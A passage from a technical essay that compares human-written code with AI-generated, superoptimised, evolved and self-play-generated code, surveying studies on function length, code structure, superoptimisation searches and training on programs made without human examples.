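| Deepest nesting | 1.25 | 0.86 | 1.08 | 0.75 | 1.13 | 0.85 |
| Halstead volume | 611 | 274 | 602 | 297 | 1,030 | 400 |

These results do not independently confirm the earlier ones, because the two papers use largely the same Python and Java data. Yet the average length of Qwen's Python functions is 4.5 lines in the first paper and 7.2 in the second. Both papers list the same number of defects in that code, so the researchers probably measured the same functions differently.

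The AI functions may be short because they do less. A docstring of about 25 words or symbols leaves out much of what a real function has to handle, and Improta and colleagues think the models omitted error handling, unusual cases and input checks. They did not test whether the functions worked. In C, their tools found about 17,000 unused inputs in the human functions and 88,000 in DeepSeek's, which suggests many of DeepSeek's functions left out part of the task. The researchers also limited answers to 512 tokens, which may have cut off the longest ones.

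The difference is much smaller with a newer model. Improta and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 a sample of 600 tasks without a length limit. Its functions had 99% as many lines as the human versions in Python, 95% in Java and 79% in C. The tasks came from a set that had caused earlier models to write faulty code, so they are not typical of the whole collection. But the results show that short functions are not a general feature of AI-written code.

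Neither paper tests how a model would divide a program into functions. In both, a person had already decided which functions should exist and what each should do, and the model only wrote the code inside them.

### Code that people kept

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, studied AI-written code in real projects. They searched GitHub for comments such as "generated by ChatGPT" and worked out which function or file each comment described. When they checked 100 functions and 100 files by hand, they found that they had identified 87 of the functions and 98 of the files correctly.

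The researchers then looked for up to two pieces of human code to compare with each AI sample. The human code had to come from the same project, be in the same language, and predate the project's first known use of AI. It also had to be within 20% of the AI code's length, with looser limits for very short pieces and when nothing suitable existed. They found matches for 36,855 functions and other small units, and for 7,471 whole files.

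Across 77 measurements, most differences were small or statistically insignificant. Mao and colleagues measured the size of the differences with Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. One of the larger structural differences was in C++, where people wrote slightly longer chains of classes built on other classes (d = 0.22). Two bell curves that far apart overlap by about 91%.

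The human and AI code differed more in duplication. About 28% of lines in the human code were duplicates, mostly of code in other files, compared with 14% in the AI code. AI-written code may therefore show less of the human habit of copying code from one file to another.

### Why the studies disagree

The matching explains much of the conflict. If an AI-written function has 10 lines, its human match will normally have 8 to 12, even if the project's functions average 25 lines. The study therefore could not have found a large difference in length, and measures that depend on length, such as the number of branches, would also tend to be similar.

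The averages in the table suggest the same thing. Subtracting one from McCabe's score and dividing by the number of lines gives a rough density of decisions. Per 100 lines, this is 24 for people and 22 for AI in Python, 19 and 16 in Java, and 19 and 20 in C. The models' functions were about half as long as people's, but they branched nearly as often per line.

Another explanation, from Mao and colleagues, is that programmers choose which AI suggestions to keep and revise them to fit the project. A function that looked out of place might have been rejected or changed before it reached the repository. Their results describe code that people and AI models produce together, while the two papers on isolated functions come closer to describing what the models produce alone. A developer who collects AI-written code from public projects would get code that people had already approved.

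### How human structure carries over

A language model learns to predict the next token in its training data, which includes a great deal of human code. If 90% of programmers write `i + 1` and 10% write `1 + i`, a well-trained model will give the two forms about those probabilities. Developers often make the output less random with a setting called temperature, T, which changes each probability pᵢ to

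pᵢ^(1/T) / Σ pⱼ^(1/T)

where the sum is over all the options. At a temperature of 0.7, the share of `i + 1` rises from 90% to about 96%. The model then writes the common human form even more consistently than people do.

Improta and colleagues found this kind of uniformity on a larger scale. They replaced names and values with labels and measured how well a simple statistical model could predict the remaining structure. In Python, the AI code was more predictable, at between 0.75 and 0.82 bits per token for the three AI models, compared with about 0.95 for the human code. Statistical models trained on human code also predicted AI code better than those trained on AI code predicted human code. This may be partly because the human code was more varied, but it suggests that AI code is closer to a narrow selection of human code than to something new.

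Replacing a human corpus with AI code could remove many traces of individual authors while making some traces shared by humans easier to learn. AI code also seems to retain the readability of human code. *Characterizing Readability Issue Patterns and the Role of Prompt Design* (2026) used 2,735 programming tasks and reports that AI-written code was about as readable as human code overall but had different readability problems.

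Instructions can lead a model to structure code for human readers even when it would not have done so otherwise. In *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans*, Borg, Tornhill and colleagues (2026) asked AI models to rewrite Python files for "maintainability and clean code". They scored the results with CodeHealth, a measure of how hard code is for people to understand, which penalises deep nesting and complicated functions. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote files with poor scores and the program still passed its tests, the score improved 82% of the time. A style guide can have a similar effect. An agent (an AI model that carries out a task in many steps) that follows the Linux kernel's limit of five to ten local variables per function will write code shaped by a belief about human memory, whatever the agent's own limits are.

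Human reviewers also influence how AI models' code is structured, because they have good reason to reject a function that is too long to check.

### Limits that belong to the models

AI models have their own limits, which might lead them to write small functions for reasons unrelated to people. The most obvious limit is the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. *A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents* (2026) calls the context window's influence dominant in current AI, and gives this as a reason to keep explanations, code and checks together in one file.

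A model's context window is too large to explain why functions are usually as short as they are. Ustynov (2026), in *Beyond Human-Readable*, estimates that an 800-line file takes up 5,000 to 10,000 tokens. At that rate, a 25-line function takes at most about 310 tokens, so a 200,000-token window holds more than 600 of them. Even if a model worked well only until the window was 40% full, as one report cited by Ustynov suggests, more than 250 would fit.

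An agent also has to open each file separately. Ustynov estimates that if the 800 lines were divided among 15 files, reading them would take 15 steps, and more than 20,000 tokens because each file needs some standard code of its own. This favours a few large files, but models can overlook information in the middle of a long text, which would favour smaller ones.

A model might also lose track of complicated code long before its context window is full. Borg and colleagues tested this with 5,000 contest programs of 60 to 120 lines, half with good CodeHealth scores and half with poor ones. All five medium-sized models broke programs with good scores less often than those with poor scores when rewriting them. Qwen3-Coder, the most reliable of the five, broke 19% of the programs with good scores and 28% of those with poor scores.

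These models apparently had trouble with some of the same code as people do. Familiarity doesn't seem to fully explain this, because the models predicted the text of good and poor programs about equally well. But the difference in how often good and poor programs were broken was smaller for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which broke 13% of the good ones and 16% of the poor ones. A 3-point difference could easily be due to chance in a test of only 1,000 programs, though the data are also consistent with a real difference of up to 7 points. If the difficulty shrinks as models improve, their own limits will become a weaker explanation for small functions.

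Either explanation makes AI code a poor contrast set. In the earlier example, human limits and habits shortened functions from an average of 60 lines to 25. Suppose AI functions for the same tasks also average 25 lines. The model may have copied the human habit, or it may have a limit of its own that happens to shorten functions by the same amount. In both cases, someone who treated the AI code as free of human influence would wrongly conclude that human limits have no effect on length.

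### Code that no person has to read

The best test would use code that agents write for other agents, with no style instructions and no human review. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) came close to this. It gave 15 AI models 36 programming problems, each divided into stages. At every stage the agent received new requirements and its own earlier code, but no record of its previous reasoning. The requirements specified only the program's external behaviour and left the code's internal structure up to the agent.

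The researchers measured how much of each program's complexity was in its most complicated functions. They gave every function a weight

w = C × √L

where C is McCabe's score and L is the number of lines. The program's "erosion" is the share of the total weight in functions with a score above 10. Suppose a program has one function with a score of 20 and 100 lines, and ten functions with a score of 3 and 9 lines each. The large function weighs 200 and the small ones weigh 90 together, so the erosion is 200/290, or 69%.

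The models' averages ranged from 49% for GPT-5.5 to 76% for Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6. Agent code was twice as eroded as the code in 473 human Python projects, and erosion increased during 77% of the runs. In one program for searching code, an agent kept adding cases to the same function until it had 117 lines. When Orlanski and colleagues asked for better code, erosion started lower but grew about as fast.

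This is the clearest sign that AI-written code can depart from human structure. It also suggests that other AI code has small functions partly because somebody asked for them. But the large functions may result from careless additions, since even the best model passed all the tests at only 14.8% of the stages. The human projects did different jobs, and many programmers deliberately keep functions below a score of 10, so the choice of threshold may exaggerate the difference. The agents had also learned to program from human code and still wrote in Python, a language designed for people.

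There is less evidence about how agents would write code to suit themselves. Ustynov argues that file sizes and layers of abstraction could change once people stop reading the code, but has not tested this. The paper's one experiment used logs, the records a program keeps of its activity. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered five questions about the same 200 events, logged in several formats. Abbreviating the log made the file 17% shorter, but the model used 67% more tokens over the whole session because it had to work out the abbreviations. It answered every question correctly in both formats.

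This small test used only one model and one set of events, and it concerns words more than program structure. Still, it suggests that agents would have a reason to keep descriptive names even if no person ever read their code. Ustynov also warns that models may make more mistakes with unfamiliar designs, because their training data contain so many examples of human ones. An agent could therefore have a reason to write small, conventional functions for another agent that learned from the same human code.

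## Replacing it with superoptimised or evolved code

A superoptimiser could write small pieces of code without learning from human programs. A compiler applies a fixed list of improvements that its developers wrote, while a superoptimiser searches possible programs for the shortest or fastest equivalent of a given program, whether or not anyone could read it. The search needs instructions to build with, a way to propose candidates, a check that each candidate does the right thing, and a measure for ranking the correct ones. Evolutionary methods need the same things but usually start from a description of the desired behaviour.

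### Massalin's search

In *Superoptimizer* (1987), Massalin described a program that tries every sequence of one instruction, then every sequence of two, and so on. The first sequence that matches the original is the shortest. One test was a function that gives the sign of a number:

```c
int sign(int x) {
    if (x > 0) return 1;
    if (x < 0) return -1;
    return 0;
}
```

A C compiler of the time turned this into nine instructions. Massalin thought that most programmers working by hand would need eight, and clever ones six. For the Motorola 68020 processor, the search found four:

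```asm
add.l   d0, d0    ; d0 = d0 + d0
subx.l  d1, d1    ; d1 = d1 - d1 - carry
negx.l  d0        ; d0 = 0 - d0 - carry
addx.l  d1, d1    ; d1 = d1 + d1 + carry
```

The number starts in the register `d0`, and the answer ends in `d1`. The carry is a bit that records whether the last addition or subtraction ran past the end of the register. The table traces three inputs through the program.

| Instruction | x = −5 | x = 0 | x = 5 |
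|---|---|---|---|
| `add.l d0, d0` | d0 = −10, carry = 1 | d0 = 0, carry = 0 | d0 = 10, carry = 0 |
| `subx.l d1, d1` | d1 = −1, carry = 1 | d1 = 0, carry = 0 | d1 = 0, carry = 0 |
| `negx.l d0` | d0 = 9, carry = 1 | d0 = 0, carry = 0 | d0 = −10, carry = 1 |
| `addx.l d1, d1` | d1 = −1 | d1 = 0 | d1 = 1 |

The first instruction doubles the number, which moves its sign bit into the carry. The second subtracts both `d1` and the carry from `d1`, leaving minus the carry whatever `d1` held before. The third sets the carry for any number except zero, and the fourth combines the two results. The C version has two decisions and this one has none, so McCabe's score drops from 3 to 1, although most people would find the shorter version much harder to follow.

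The search depends on fast checking. Massalin's first version compared programs algebraically, tested about 40 a second and could not get beyond programs of three instructions. The next version ran each program on a few inputs and tested 50,000 a second. For the sign function, Massalin tried −1000, 0 and 456 first, because they quickly rule out most wrong programs, and then every number from −1024 to 1024. Massalin read through the programs that passed and had not yet found a wrong one.

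Program length still severely limits the search. With 40 choices for each instruction, the search would get through every four-instruction program in under a minute, but the 12-instruction programs would take about ten million years. Massalin reached 12 instructions in several hours by allowing only a few kinds of instruction and skipping any sequence that contained a piece with a known shorter equivalent.

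### STOKE's random search

Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken (2012), in *Stochastic Superoptimization*, gave up on trying everything. Their program, STOKE, keeps one candidate and repeatedly proposes a random change to it. About half the time it changes one of an instruction's inputs. Otherwise it changes the operation, swaps two instructions, or replaces or deletes a whole instruction. Each candidate R has a cost:

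c(R) = eq(R) + perf(R)

The first term measures errors. STOKE runs the candidate on 32 test inputs by default, counts the wrong bits in its answers, and adds penalties for faults such as reading forbidden memory. A correct value in the wrong register adds only a small penalty, so a nearly correct candidate gets partial credit. The second term estimates running time by adding up each instruction's usual delay.

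STOKE accepts a change from R to R* with probability

min(1, e^(−β[c(R*) − c(R)]))

The search always accepts a change that lowers the cost. With β = 0.1, the value Schkufza and colleagues used, it has a 37% chance of accepting a change that adds 10 to the cost, and a less than 1% chance of accepting one that adds 50. Accepting some bad changes helps the search escape from programs that no single change can improve.

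Proving that two programs are equivalent is slow. STOKE could run nearly 500,000 tests a second but fewer than 100 proofs, so it attempts a proof only when a candidate passes every test. If the proof fails, STOKE adds the input that exposed the difference to its tests.

One of the test programs was a multiplication routine from the encryption library OpenSSL. STOKE's 11-instruction version was 16 lines shorter than GCC's fully optimised version, 1.6 times as fast, and slightly faster than an expert's handwritten code. GCC had split one large multiplication into four smaller ones and combined the results, while STOKE found a processor instruction that does the large multiplication in one step.

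The starting point of the search matters to anyone who wants code free of human influence. When an early version of STOKE started from compiled code, it usually produced something similar to GCC's output and rarely matched an expert. A later version added a first phase that starts from random instructions and ignores speed. Code found this way need not use the original program's method, which step-by-step improvement may preserve.

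STOKE handles loop-free code of up to 50 instructions. Its cost function can also give wrong programs good scores. For example, if a program should round numbers up to the next power of two, a candidate that always returns zero scores almost perfectly, because the correct answer has only one 1 bit.

### Souper and the compiler's intermediate form

*Souper* (Sasnauskas, Ketema and colleagues, 2017) describes a tool that works on LLVM's intermediate representation. The tool picks a whole-number value in a program, traces back the calculations that produced it, and gathers anything it can infer about their inputs from the program's branches. It then looks for a more efficient way to get the same value, trying first a constant or an existing value, then one new instruction, then two.

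An automated solver proposes a replacement that works for some inputs, then looks for an input on which the replacement fails. If it finds one, it uses that input to rule out bad candidates and tries again. If it can show that no such input exists, the replacement is correct.

In one example, a function adds 3, 2, 1 or 0 to a number, depending on the number's remainder after division by four, and returns the new remainder. The result is always 3, so Souper replaces the whole calculation, including the four cases a programmer had laid out for a reader, with that constant.

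Souper changes small details of a human-written program but leaves most of its organisation alone. It cannot handle loops, memory or fractional numbers, and by default it skips fragments that take up more than about 1 KB as text. It also stops tracing when it reaches a value from another function, so it leaves function boundaries where they were. When Sasnauskas and colleagues used Souper to help compile LLVM's own C and C++ compiler, letting it insert only constants, the resulting compiler was 4.4% smaller but about 2% slower.

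### AlphaDev's sorting routines

*Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) describes AlphaDev, a DeepMind system that learned to write short sorting routines by playing a game. Each move adds one processor instruction to the program, and the score depends on how well the program sorts test inputs and on how short or fast it is. A neural network learns from earlier games which moves are promising, so AlphaDev needs no human examples of sorting.

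AlphaDev found a routine that sorts three numbers in 17 instructions, one fewer than the best human routine, and another that sorts five numbers in 42 instead of 46. It shortened one routine by simplifying a step that found the smallest of three values, A, B and C. An earlier step had already ensured that B was no larger than C, so comparing A with B was enough.

The savings were larger for routines that accept lists of different lengths. For lists of up to five numbers, AlphaDev's routine has 63 instructions, compared with 115 in the human version. The human routine for up to four numbers checks the length and calls a separate sorter for each case. AlphaDev's is shorter because it reuses the three-number sorter, sorting the first three numbers and then, if there is a fourth, inserting it in order.

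Mankowitz and colleagues stated that no program could sort three numbers in fewer than 17 instructions. *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev* (Neri, 2023) gave two counterexamples. LLVM's standard C++ library has included some of AlphaDev's routines, so compiled programs written by people may already contain a little machine-designed code.

### Language models as superoptimisers

Since 2025, several projects have used language models to propose improvements to code. *LPO* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) takes short sequences of instructions without jumps from existing programs and prompts a model for a better version. LLVM's optimiser tidies the answer, and a separate program tries to prove it correct. If the proof fails, the model is given an input for which its answer is wrong and gets one more attempt. Of 25 improvements that LLVM was known to miss, LPO found up to 22 and Souper found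 15. Souper failed most often because a fragment contained instructions it doesn't support.

Wei, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *SuperCoder*, used language models to optimise whole programs, drawn from a collection of 8,072 assembly programs that average 130 lines and include loops. Claude Opus 4's versions passed all the tests 51.5% of the time. The researchers then trained a small model with 7 billion parameters, rewarding it only when its program passed every test and giving larger rewards for faster programs. Its programs passed all the tests 95.0% of the time and were on average 1.46 times as fast as GCC's at `-O3`, counting any failure as no change in speed. Passing the tests doesn't prove that a program is correct, since it could still be wrong on other inputs.

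This experiment used human code throughout. The assembly came from people's entries in programming contests, the prompts included the original C source, and the models had learned to program from human code. *Can Large Language Models Recover Semantic Optimization Opportunities That Compilers Miss?* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) goes further by giving models the documentation, tests and surrounding code, which can reveal facts that a compiler can't establish. The best model's rewrites were correct 94.8% of the time. This approach makes programs faster by using more of what people wrote, whereas someone cleaning a corpus wants to use less of it.

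The table compares the length of code that each system handles.

| System | Code it handles | How it checks the result | Uses a model trained on human code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massalin's search | About 12 instructions | Test inputs, then reading by hand | No |
| STOKE | Up to 50 instructions | Test inputs, then proof | No |
| Souper | Fragments of up to about 1 KB of text | Proof | No |
| AlphaDev | 17 to 63 instructions in the sorting tests | Test inputs | No |
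| LPO | Short sequences without jumps | Proof | Yes |
| SuperCoder | 130 lines on average, with loops | Test inputs | Yes |

The language models here are old, and current ones could probably handle longer programs. But the systems that rely least on human code produce at most a few dozen instructions, far too few to show how a designer without human limits would organise a large program. *Super-Analysis for Aggressive yet Scalable Compiler Optimization* (Ebrahimzadeh and Shaikhha, 2026) still describes superoptimisers as taking up to hours and working only on small pieces of code. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Generalizing Peephole Optimizations* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) attributes this mainly to the number of candidates, which grows exponentially as sequences get more complex.

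### Thompson's evolved circuit

Evolution can produce designs even stranger than Massalin's sign function. In 1996 Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, evolved a circuit on a chip that software can rewire. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. It could use a 10 by 10 block of cells but had no clock, the regular signal that normally synchronises a circuit's parts.

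Each design was a string of 1,800 bits that set up the cells. Thompson began with 50 random designs, loaded each onto the real chip, played it ten half-second tones and scored its output. Designs that scored higher were more likely to contribute bits to the next generation, with occasional random changes. Within 5,000 generations, the circuit distinguished the tones almost perfectly.

Thompson then held cells at a constant value to see which ones mattered. Most of the 100 made no difference, but a few affected the circuit's performance even though no chain of connections led from them to the output. Thompson suggested that they influenced their neighbours through the power supply or through electromagnetic effects. The circuit also worked worse when Thompson moved it to another part of the same chip.

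A human engineer would avoid such effects, because they make a circuit impossible to understand from its diagram. Thompson's result shows that selecting only for behaviour need not produce a design that people can follow. The circuit would also make poor training data, because its behaviour depends on the physical chip as well as the 1,800 bits, so a model trained only on the bits could not learn why the design works.

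### Genetic programming and useless code

Genetic programming applies the same idea to software. John Koza, who popularised it in the early 1990s, represented programs as trees, like the syntax trees a parser produces. The method starts with random trees and scores them on a set of tests. It then makes new programs from the better ones, mostly by replacing a branch of one parent with a branch from another, and repeats this for many generations.

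The programs tend to grow without getting better, a problem known as bloat. A program that should calculate x² might end up as

x · x + (y − y) · (3 + x · (y + 7))

Everything after the first plus sign comes to zero, however large the last bracket grows.

One explanation is that useless code protects useful code. Suppose a program has u useful parts and v useless ones, a swap replaces one part at random, and replacing any useful part ruins the program. The chance that the program still works is then

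v / (u + v)

A random change to an evolving program does no harm if it hits a useless part. The chance of this is zero for a program with ten useful parts and no useless ones, but adding 90 useless parts raises it to 90%. Bloated programs therefore leave more working descendants, even though the useless code never improves a score. Another explanation for the bloat is that far more long programs than short ones behave in any given way, so random changes tend to lead to long ones.

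A compiler can remove some of this code, such as `y - y` for whole numbers, but it has to keep anything it cannot prove useless. Users can also add a length penalty to the score, but program size then depends partly on the penalty they choose.

Bloat in evolved code would distort a comparison with human code. In the earlier example, human limits and habits shortened functions from 60 lines to 25. If evolved functions do the same tasks in 200 lines, of which 140 do nothing, counting every line would make the reduction look like 175 lines instead of 35.

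Evolved programs do not establish where function boundaries would fall either. Basic genetic programming produces a single tree. Koza added reusable functions, but in the original version the user normally chose how many there were and how many inputs each took. The simulated networks that evolved modules when connections were penalised are more informative about boundaries, but they were tiny.

### What people still choose

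If a superoptimiser tries every candidate program and always breaks ties in the same way, its output depends only on what a fragment does. Two programmers who wrote the same calculation differently will therefore get identical code. This makes it a perfect anonymiser for short fragments without loops or memory, but no perfect anonymiser can exist for programs in general.

The new code keeps the fragment's behaviour, which people chose. Massalin's longest result, which the search found in three pieces, converts eight decimal digits to binary. Probably only creatures that count in tens would need that conversion. Thompson's two tones also differ by a factor of ten.

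People chose the instructions too. The four-instruction sign function relies on adding and subtracting with a carry, which the designers of the 68020 chose to include. When Massalin tried some of the same tasks on a processor that could not add with a carry, every program was longer. STOKE takes its constants from a prepared list. Even the tests reflect human choices, since −1000 is a number that a person would think of.

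Conventions can also shape the code inside a fragment. Sasnauskas and colleagues report that Souper found a way to test whether a number is odd with one instruction, but LLVM's optimiser would change it back to the usual two because its developers had settled on that form. LPO passes every candidate through the same optimiser, so its results follow the same conventions.

These influences have a limit that can be written down. Let H stand for facts about human minds, S for everything people supply to the search, and O for the code that comes out. If H can affect O only through S, then

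I(H; O) ≤ I(H; S)

where I measures how much knowing one thing reveals about another. The search cannot add information about people beyond what they put in, so someone could inspect the specification instead of the whole corpus. For AlphaDev, S is a sorting task, some instructions, a scoring rule and the design of the learning system, all of which a person could review. For Souper, S also includes every fragment cut from human programs, so it is nearly as hard to inspect as the corpus it was meant to replace. When a language model proposes the code, S includes its training data as well.

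### How much code, and how varied

Souper's results give a rough idea of how large a superoptimised corpus could be. While compiling LLVM and its C and C++ compiler, nearly three million lines in all, Souper found about 7,900 distinct improvements. In a separate test on the Windows kernel, with a limit of one minute per fragment, it improved 935 of 15,846 distinct fragments, which is at most 17 minutes of computing per improvement. The estimate below assumes that both rates hold for a billion lines of human code and that an improved fragment is 50 tokens long.

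| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct improved fragments | 7,900 for every 3 million lines | 2.6 million |
| Size of the corpus | 50 tokens for each fragment | 130 million tokens |
| Computing time | 17 minutes for each fragment | 84 years on one processor core |

With 10,000 cores, the work would take about three days, so computing power is not the obstacle. But 130 million tokens is about 0.02% of the 546 billion that Meta used to train LLM Compiler. The true figure might be lower, because new programs increasingly repeat fragments of earlier ones.

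Souper's stored results suggest a larger corpus, though still a small one. According to *Future Directions for Optimizing Compilers* (2018), its records took up 149 MB after it had compiled 3.5 million lines of LLVM, or about 43 bytes a line. At that rate, a billion lines would produce 43 GB of records. If 6% of the records are successes, as in the Windows test, and a token takes up about three bytes, the successful records would contain about 850 million tokens, including the original fragments.

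Volume is easy to add, but variety is not. Liao and colleagues show how one improvement can become a general rule. In their example, ⊕ compares two numbers bit by bit and gives 1 where they differ, while & gives 1 where both have a 1:

((x ⊕ 173) & 94) ⊕ 57 = (x & 94) ⊕ 53

The same shortcut works for any three constants on the left if the last constant on the right is calculated to match. If each of the three can be any whole number from 0 to 255, the rule has about 16.8 million instances, but a model would learn almost nothing new after the first few thousand.

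Short optimal programs also share patterns that no person designed. The first two steps of Massalin's sign function, which extract the sign of a number, also appear in a program for absolute values. This repetition comes from the processor, so recurring patterns in code are not enough to show that a person wrote it.

Language models could supply more code. Wei and colleagues drew on an archive of over 8 million C and C++ contest entries. If a model rewrote every entry at 130 lines each and eight tokens a line, and 95% of the rewrites passed their tests, the result would be about 8 billion tokens. But many entries solve the same problems, and the models would reintroduce what they had learned from human code.

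Evolution on physical hardware is far too slow to be practical. Testing 50 designs for 5,000 generations, at five seconds each, takes about two weeks and yields 225 bytes, so one chip would produce about 6 KB a year. Genetic programming is much faster. If a run takes one core an hour, 10,000 cores could complete 88 million runs in a year. At 50 tokens each, the winning programs would total about 4 billion tokens. To avoid repetition, someone would have to supply 88 million different tasks. The other programs in each run would add little, because they are mostly failures or close relatives of the winner. Programs that solve no set task would remove the need for so many tasks, but they raise different problems.

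Superoptimised code is more useful as a contrast set than as a replacement corpus. Each superoptimised fragment does the same job as the human fragment it came from, and such an exact match is hard to get any other way. A researcher could, for example, count how often people use a branch where the machine's version has none, and calculate a likelihood ratio for that habit. The human fragments should be taken before compiler optimisation, which removes many of the differences. The machine's versions should come from an exhaustive search or a random start, since a search that modifies the human code step by step may keep the human method. The comparison can cover choices within a few dozen instructions, but not how people divide programs into functions and modules.

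## Replacing it with programs generated without human examples

A computer can generate programs that aren't designed for any task, run them, and train a model on their output, instead of evolving programs for set tasks. Most random programs produce nothing worth learning, so the hard part is choosing which ones to run.

### Weighting programs by length

The usual starting point is to favour short programs. Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, proposed setting the probability of a sequence by the length of the programs that produce it. Imagine a universal machine, which can run any program, and feed it random bits. A particular program p of ℓ(p) bits comes up with probability 2^(−ℓ(p)). The probability that the output starts with a sequence x is then

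M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p))

where the sum is over every program whose output starts with x.

Coin flips produce a sequence of 1,000 alternating zeros and ones with probability 2^(−1,000), but if a 40-bit program prints it, M assigns it a probability of at least 2^(−40). *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (Bloem, 2025) explains the difference with two monkeys. A monkey at a typewriter has to type every letter of Shakespeare correctly, while a monkey at a computer only has to type a program that prints Shakespeare. That program can be shorter than the plays because language has patterns.

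Predictions based on M improve quickly. Suppose the shortest program that can simulate the source of a sequence is K bits long. The expected squared errors then add up to at most K ln 2, even over an infinite sequence. Nobody can calculate M exactly, though, because some programs run forever and no general method can identify them. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) therefore stopped each program after 1,000 steps or 256 symbols of output. They trained neural networks to predict the outputs, and some of what the networks learned carried over to other tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings.

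An approximation loses much of the guarantee. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) cites Tom Sterkenburg's finding that no computable approximation can have any of the ideal method's optimality properties. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, calculated how large the errors can get. If a learner's log loss is on average η bits per sequence higher than the ideal method's, its extra error, averaged over all sources, is at most about η. For a single source to which the ideal method gives a weight of w, the extra error can be as high as about η/w, which is more than ten million when η = 0.01 and w = 2^(−30).

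Human programmers are a very complicated source, so their weight is tiny, and the theory gives almost no guarantee about how well such a learner would predict their code. This might suit someone who wants a model ignorant of people, but the guarantee is just as weak for much of the engineering the model is supposed to do, because databases and network protocols are also complicated.

Weighting programs by length does not by itself exclude human influence either. Grau-Moya and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, a predictor can remain universal even when the weights change a great deal. They hoped to use this freedom to favour programs relevant to human tasks, whereas someone trying to remove human influence from a corpus would want the opposite.

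Bloem generated data with random neural networks instead of random programs. Bloem fed random characters into a network with random weights, then passed some of the output through more random networks. A model trained on the results predicted Wikipedia and source code better than a simple statistical model that uses at most the five preceding characters. It did worse than the simple model on most of the artificial tests, some of which had very simple rules. Bloem writes that a model trained this way is guaranteed to contain no sensitive data, but tuned the training settings partly on Wikipedia and code.

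### Two models that train together

Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, let a model learn which programs to run. Two neural networks, a generator and a learner, start with random weights and repeat four steps:

1. The generator writes a batch of programs. The researchers' software adds some older programs and some slightly altered copies of successful ones.
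2. A universal machine runs every program and records its output.
3. The learner trains to predict each output one byte at a time.
4. The generator trains to write more programs like those that earned high rewards.

The programs are in a version of Brainf*ck, a deliberately tiny language with eight instructions. They move left or right along a row of memory cells, add or subtract one, read or write a byte, and open or close a loop. Any string of instructions will run, because the machine ignores unmatched brackets. Here is one of the simplest programs that the generator found:

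```
+[.++]
```

The first `+` changes a cell from 0 to 1. The machine then repeats the part in brackets until the cell is zero. Each time, it writes the value and adds two, so the output is 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on. Cells return to 0 after 255, so an odd value stays odd and never reaches zero. The machine stops the program once it has written enough.

Cowsik and colleagues first considered rewarding programs whose outputs the learner found hard to predict. A generator could exploit that reward by printing random bytes, which stay hard forever and teach nothing. They chose this reward instead:

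r = | Σ gₖ · sₖ · dₖ |

The sum is over the learner's weights. The gradient gₖ measures how the error on this output would change if weight k increased slightly, dₖ is how far that weight has moved since the halfway point of training so far, and sₖ adjusts for the training method's step size for that weight. The reward is therefore high when learning from the new output would change the same weights that recent learning has been changing.

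Suppose the learner has two weights, both with s = 1, and only the first has moved, by 3. An output with gradients of 2 and 0 receives a reward of 6. An output that the learner already predicts well has gradients near zero and receives almost no reward. Random bytes might produce gradients of 0 and 2, which give no reward because earlier training made no lasting change to the second weight.

A penalty also keeps the generator close to the length-based weighting. Under that weighting, each extra symbol makes a program 19 times less likely, because there are 19 possible symbols (eight instructions, ten shortcuts and an end marker).

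### Results on text, code, images and music

Cowsik and colleagues tested the learners on natural data without training them on any. The table shows the average bits needed to encode each byte using the combined predictions of four learners, each with about a million parameters. Guessing evenly among all 256 byte values takes 8 bits per byte. For the middle column, the researchers shuffled the rewards so that each program received another's reward.

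| Test data | Unguided programs | Self-play, shuffled rewards | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | 7.75 | 5.96 | 5.34 |
| C source code | 7.92 | 4.79 | 4.16 |
| Small colour images | 7.83 | 7.14 | 5.96 |
| Melodies | 7.09 | 3.26 | 2.20 |
| Random bytes | 8.02 | 8.02 | 8.02 |

Learning from unguided programs was little better than guessing for everything except melodies. Among 164 million unguided programs, the researchers found 1,526 that printed steadily rising sequences like the one above, but none that printed Fibonacci numbers, powers, squares or cubes. The generator had produced all of these by round 512, after roughly half a million new programs.

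The shuffled rewards preserved about three quarters of the improvement on text and 83% of the improvement on code, although they no longer indicated which programs were useful. Other parts of the method may therefore account for much of the improvement. One candidate is the archive of programs to alter, which the researchers designed to keep a mixture of lengths and depths of nested loops.

Random grammars, which build sequences by repeatedly replacing symbols according to fixed rules, were better training data than self-play for predicting text and code, but self-play was much better for images, music and speech. Nested rules suit text and code, so someone who wanted only a programming model might do better with random grammars, which are also simpler.

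Models trained on natural data are still far ahead. In *PRECOCIAL*, Gu, Payani and Ellis (2026) trained networks of about 0.7 million parameters directly on human data. Their results work out to about 2.5 bits per byte on Wikipedia articles and 1.7 on Python code. The self-play learners needed more than twice as many bits, though the comparison is rough because the test data differ from those in the table. On code, the self-play learners' uncertainty was equivalent to choosing among about 18 equally likely bytes, compared with about three for the networks trained on Python.

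Larger learners did better. Cowsik and colleagues trained some with up to 24 million parameters and described the trend with the formula

L = E + A · C^(−α)

where L is the loss in bits per byte, C is the amount of computing and E is a floor that more computing cannot lower. The exponent α says how quickly the loss approaches the floor.

| Data | α with self-play | Published α for natural data |
|---|---|---|
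| Text | 0.123 | 0.048 to 0.099 |
| Images | 0.145 | 0.065 to 0.10 |
| C source code | 0.116 | 0.17 (code in general) |
| Melodies | 0.249 | None found |

With an exponent of 0.116, halving the distance to the floor for C code takes about 390 times as much computing, compared with about 60 times for an exponent of 0.17. The exponents for text and images look better than the published ones, but they don't show that self-play would catch up, because its floor is higher. More self-play cannot teach a model how English words are spelled or what C's library functions are called.

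### The human influence that remains

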